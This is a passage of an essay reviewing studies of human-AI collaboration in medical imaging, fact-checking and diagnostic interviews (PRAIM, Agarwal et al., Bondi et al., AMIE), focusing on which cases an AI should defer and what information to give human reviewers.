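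Radiologists in the study chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, without randomisation, and they could see the label before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to their usual software for the others, so the AI group contained more easy cases. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI software and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which balanced the groups by label and by the radiologists involved. The adjustment goes in the expected direction and several checks supported it, but it can't exclude unmeasured differences between the groups.

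More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, so treating them could do more harm than good.

PRAIM is most useful as evidence about what information to give reviewers and how they respond to it. The alert showed radiologists a specific place to look, and they accepted about half of the alerts they saw. The label provides little evidence about how to choose which cases to escalate, because radiologists still read every case.

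### When half of the cases are cancers

In PRAIM, about 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, but real problems are much more common among escalated cases, as described earlier, and this can change how a reviewer judges them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had flagged 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, the radiologists flagged 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

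With AI support, the radiologists moved back towards their usual reluctance to raise an alarm. They flagged 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. They missed 23 more cancers than without it, but correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its ratings understated the risk in this set. The support did more harm than good if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

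This experiment tested how reviewers respond, and the laboratory setting may itself have made radiologists quicker to flag a case. It still suggests that if an AI agent tells a reviewer how likely a fault is, the figure should apply to the cases the agent escalates rather than to all the cases it sees.

### What radiologists know and the AI does not

The mammography studies compare whole systems. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, instead varied the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history separately. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so the history represents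 what a reviewer may know that an AI does not. The study used the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did use the predictions, which moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

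To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = (AI's evidence)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88.

Someone who weighed both correctly would have exponents of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, which is a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

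The second mistake can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the image, the AI's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to go below 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's figure as independent evidence becomes more worried, because 30% is higher than the usual 10%. Under the fitted formula, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 59%.

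Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction, and showing the prediction doesn't save the radiologist time. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist usually does better without seeing the prediction. Most cases should therefore go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

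In the study's example, a radiologist's reading for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, costs $10. If missing an opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

This recommendation depends on the mistakes radiologists made in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, so better training could change the recommendation. The AI also dates from 2019 and supplied only probabilities, whereas an agent that explains its findings gives a reviewer more information.

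Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has also argued in a journal editorial for separate roles for AI and humans. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he expects the discussion to change entirely once AI can handle the range of tasks a senior medical resident does.

### What to tell a reviewer about a deferred case

When an AI defers a case to a person because it is uncertain, the operator has to decide what to tell that person. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this using wildlife conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, where "selective prediction" means that the AI answers some cases and defers the others. They varied whether people knew that the AI had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. Telling people about the deferral without showing them the prediction significantly improved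 their accuracy. A plausible reason is that knowing about the deferral prompts people to look carefully, while seeing a low-confidence prediction can mislead them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines together which cases to send to people and what information to show them. Members of the public judged whether factual statements were true, aided by estimates from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate x of the probability that a statement was true before giving their own answer. Their answers were used to measure V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the best rule lets the AI decide every case where that probability exceeds V(x).

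At an estimate of 50%, the AI is no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was above 69% or below 33%, people would have done better by following the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
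| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's estimate helped people considerably when they judged every statement. When they received only the uncertain statements, seeing the estimate added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The estimates for those statements were all fairly close to 50%, so they contained little information. People who didn't see individual estimates still knew that 57% of the statements they received were true.

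Both experiments suggest that a reviewer gains little from an uncertain AI's best guess. Bondi and colleagues found it better to withhold the guess. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the guess made no measurable difference. Neither result is a reason to withhold findings. A coding agent that has discovered a race condition can tell the chief executive something they couldn't have found themselves, which is far more useful than a probability near 50%.

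The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 50%, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgement. They under-used the AI mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge, whereas the radiologists knew roughly how good they were but gave the AI too little weight.

The benefit of sharing the work with people shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky applied their measurements of human behaviour to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. It classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. The best rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Their calculation of the best rule assumes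 people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The people they studied also had no special knowledge of the statements, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who know things the AI can't look up.

### AI takes the history and a physician decides

An AI can also gather the information for a case and leave every decision to a person. Google has tested this with AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of AMIE to take a patient's history without giving personal medical advice. A separate program checked each message for such advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician could read the full conversation,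 edit the note and the message, and either approve the message or ask to see the patient.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had prepared each case, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
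|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the human groups' notes, probably because AMIE's were wordier.

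The reviewing physician's edits didn't improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of AMIE's cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. The independent raters approved of the physician's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, though this was more often than for either human group. They most often objected that the physician hadn't edited the note appropriately. A physician who must approve the advice takes responsibility for it but may still miss its errors.

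Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally work under these restrictions. The study tests the information handed to the reviewer and, through the reviewer's edits, the response to it. Every case went to a physician, so the study doesn't test the choice of which cases to escalate.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a newer version of AMIE at a clinic in Boston. It interviewed 100 real patients up to five days before their urgent care appointments. This time AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, before their own clinician had reviewed them. A physician other than the patient's clinician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. The patient's clinician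 received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, so their opinions weren't independent of AMIE's.

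The Boston study shows that the handover can work with real patients, and clinicians reported that it helped them prepare. The study can't show whether the handover improved their decisions, because there was no comparison group without AMIE. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so AMIE didn't have to recognise which cases were unsuitable for it. The arrangement also can't have saved physicians much time overall, since one had to watch each conversation in full.
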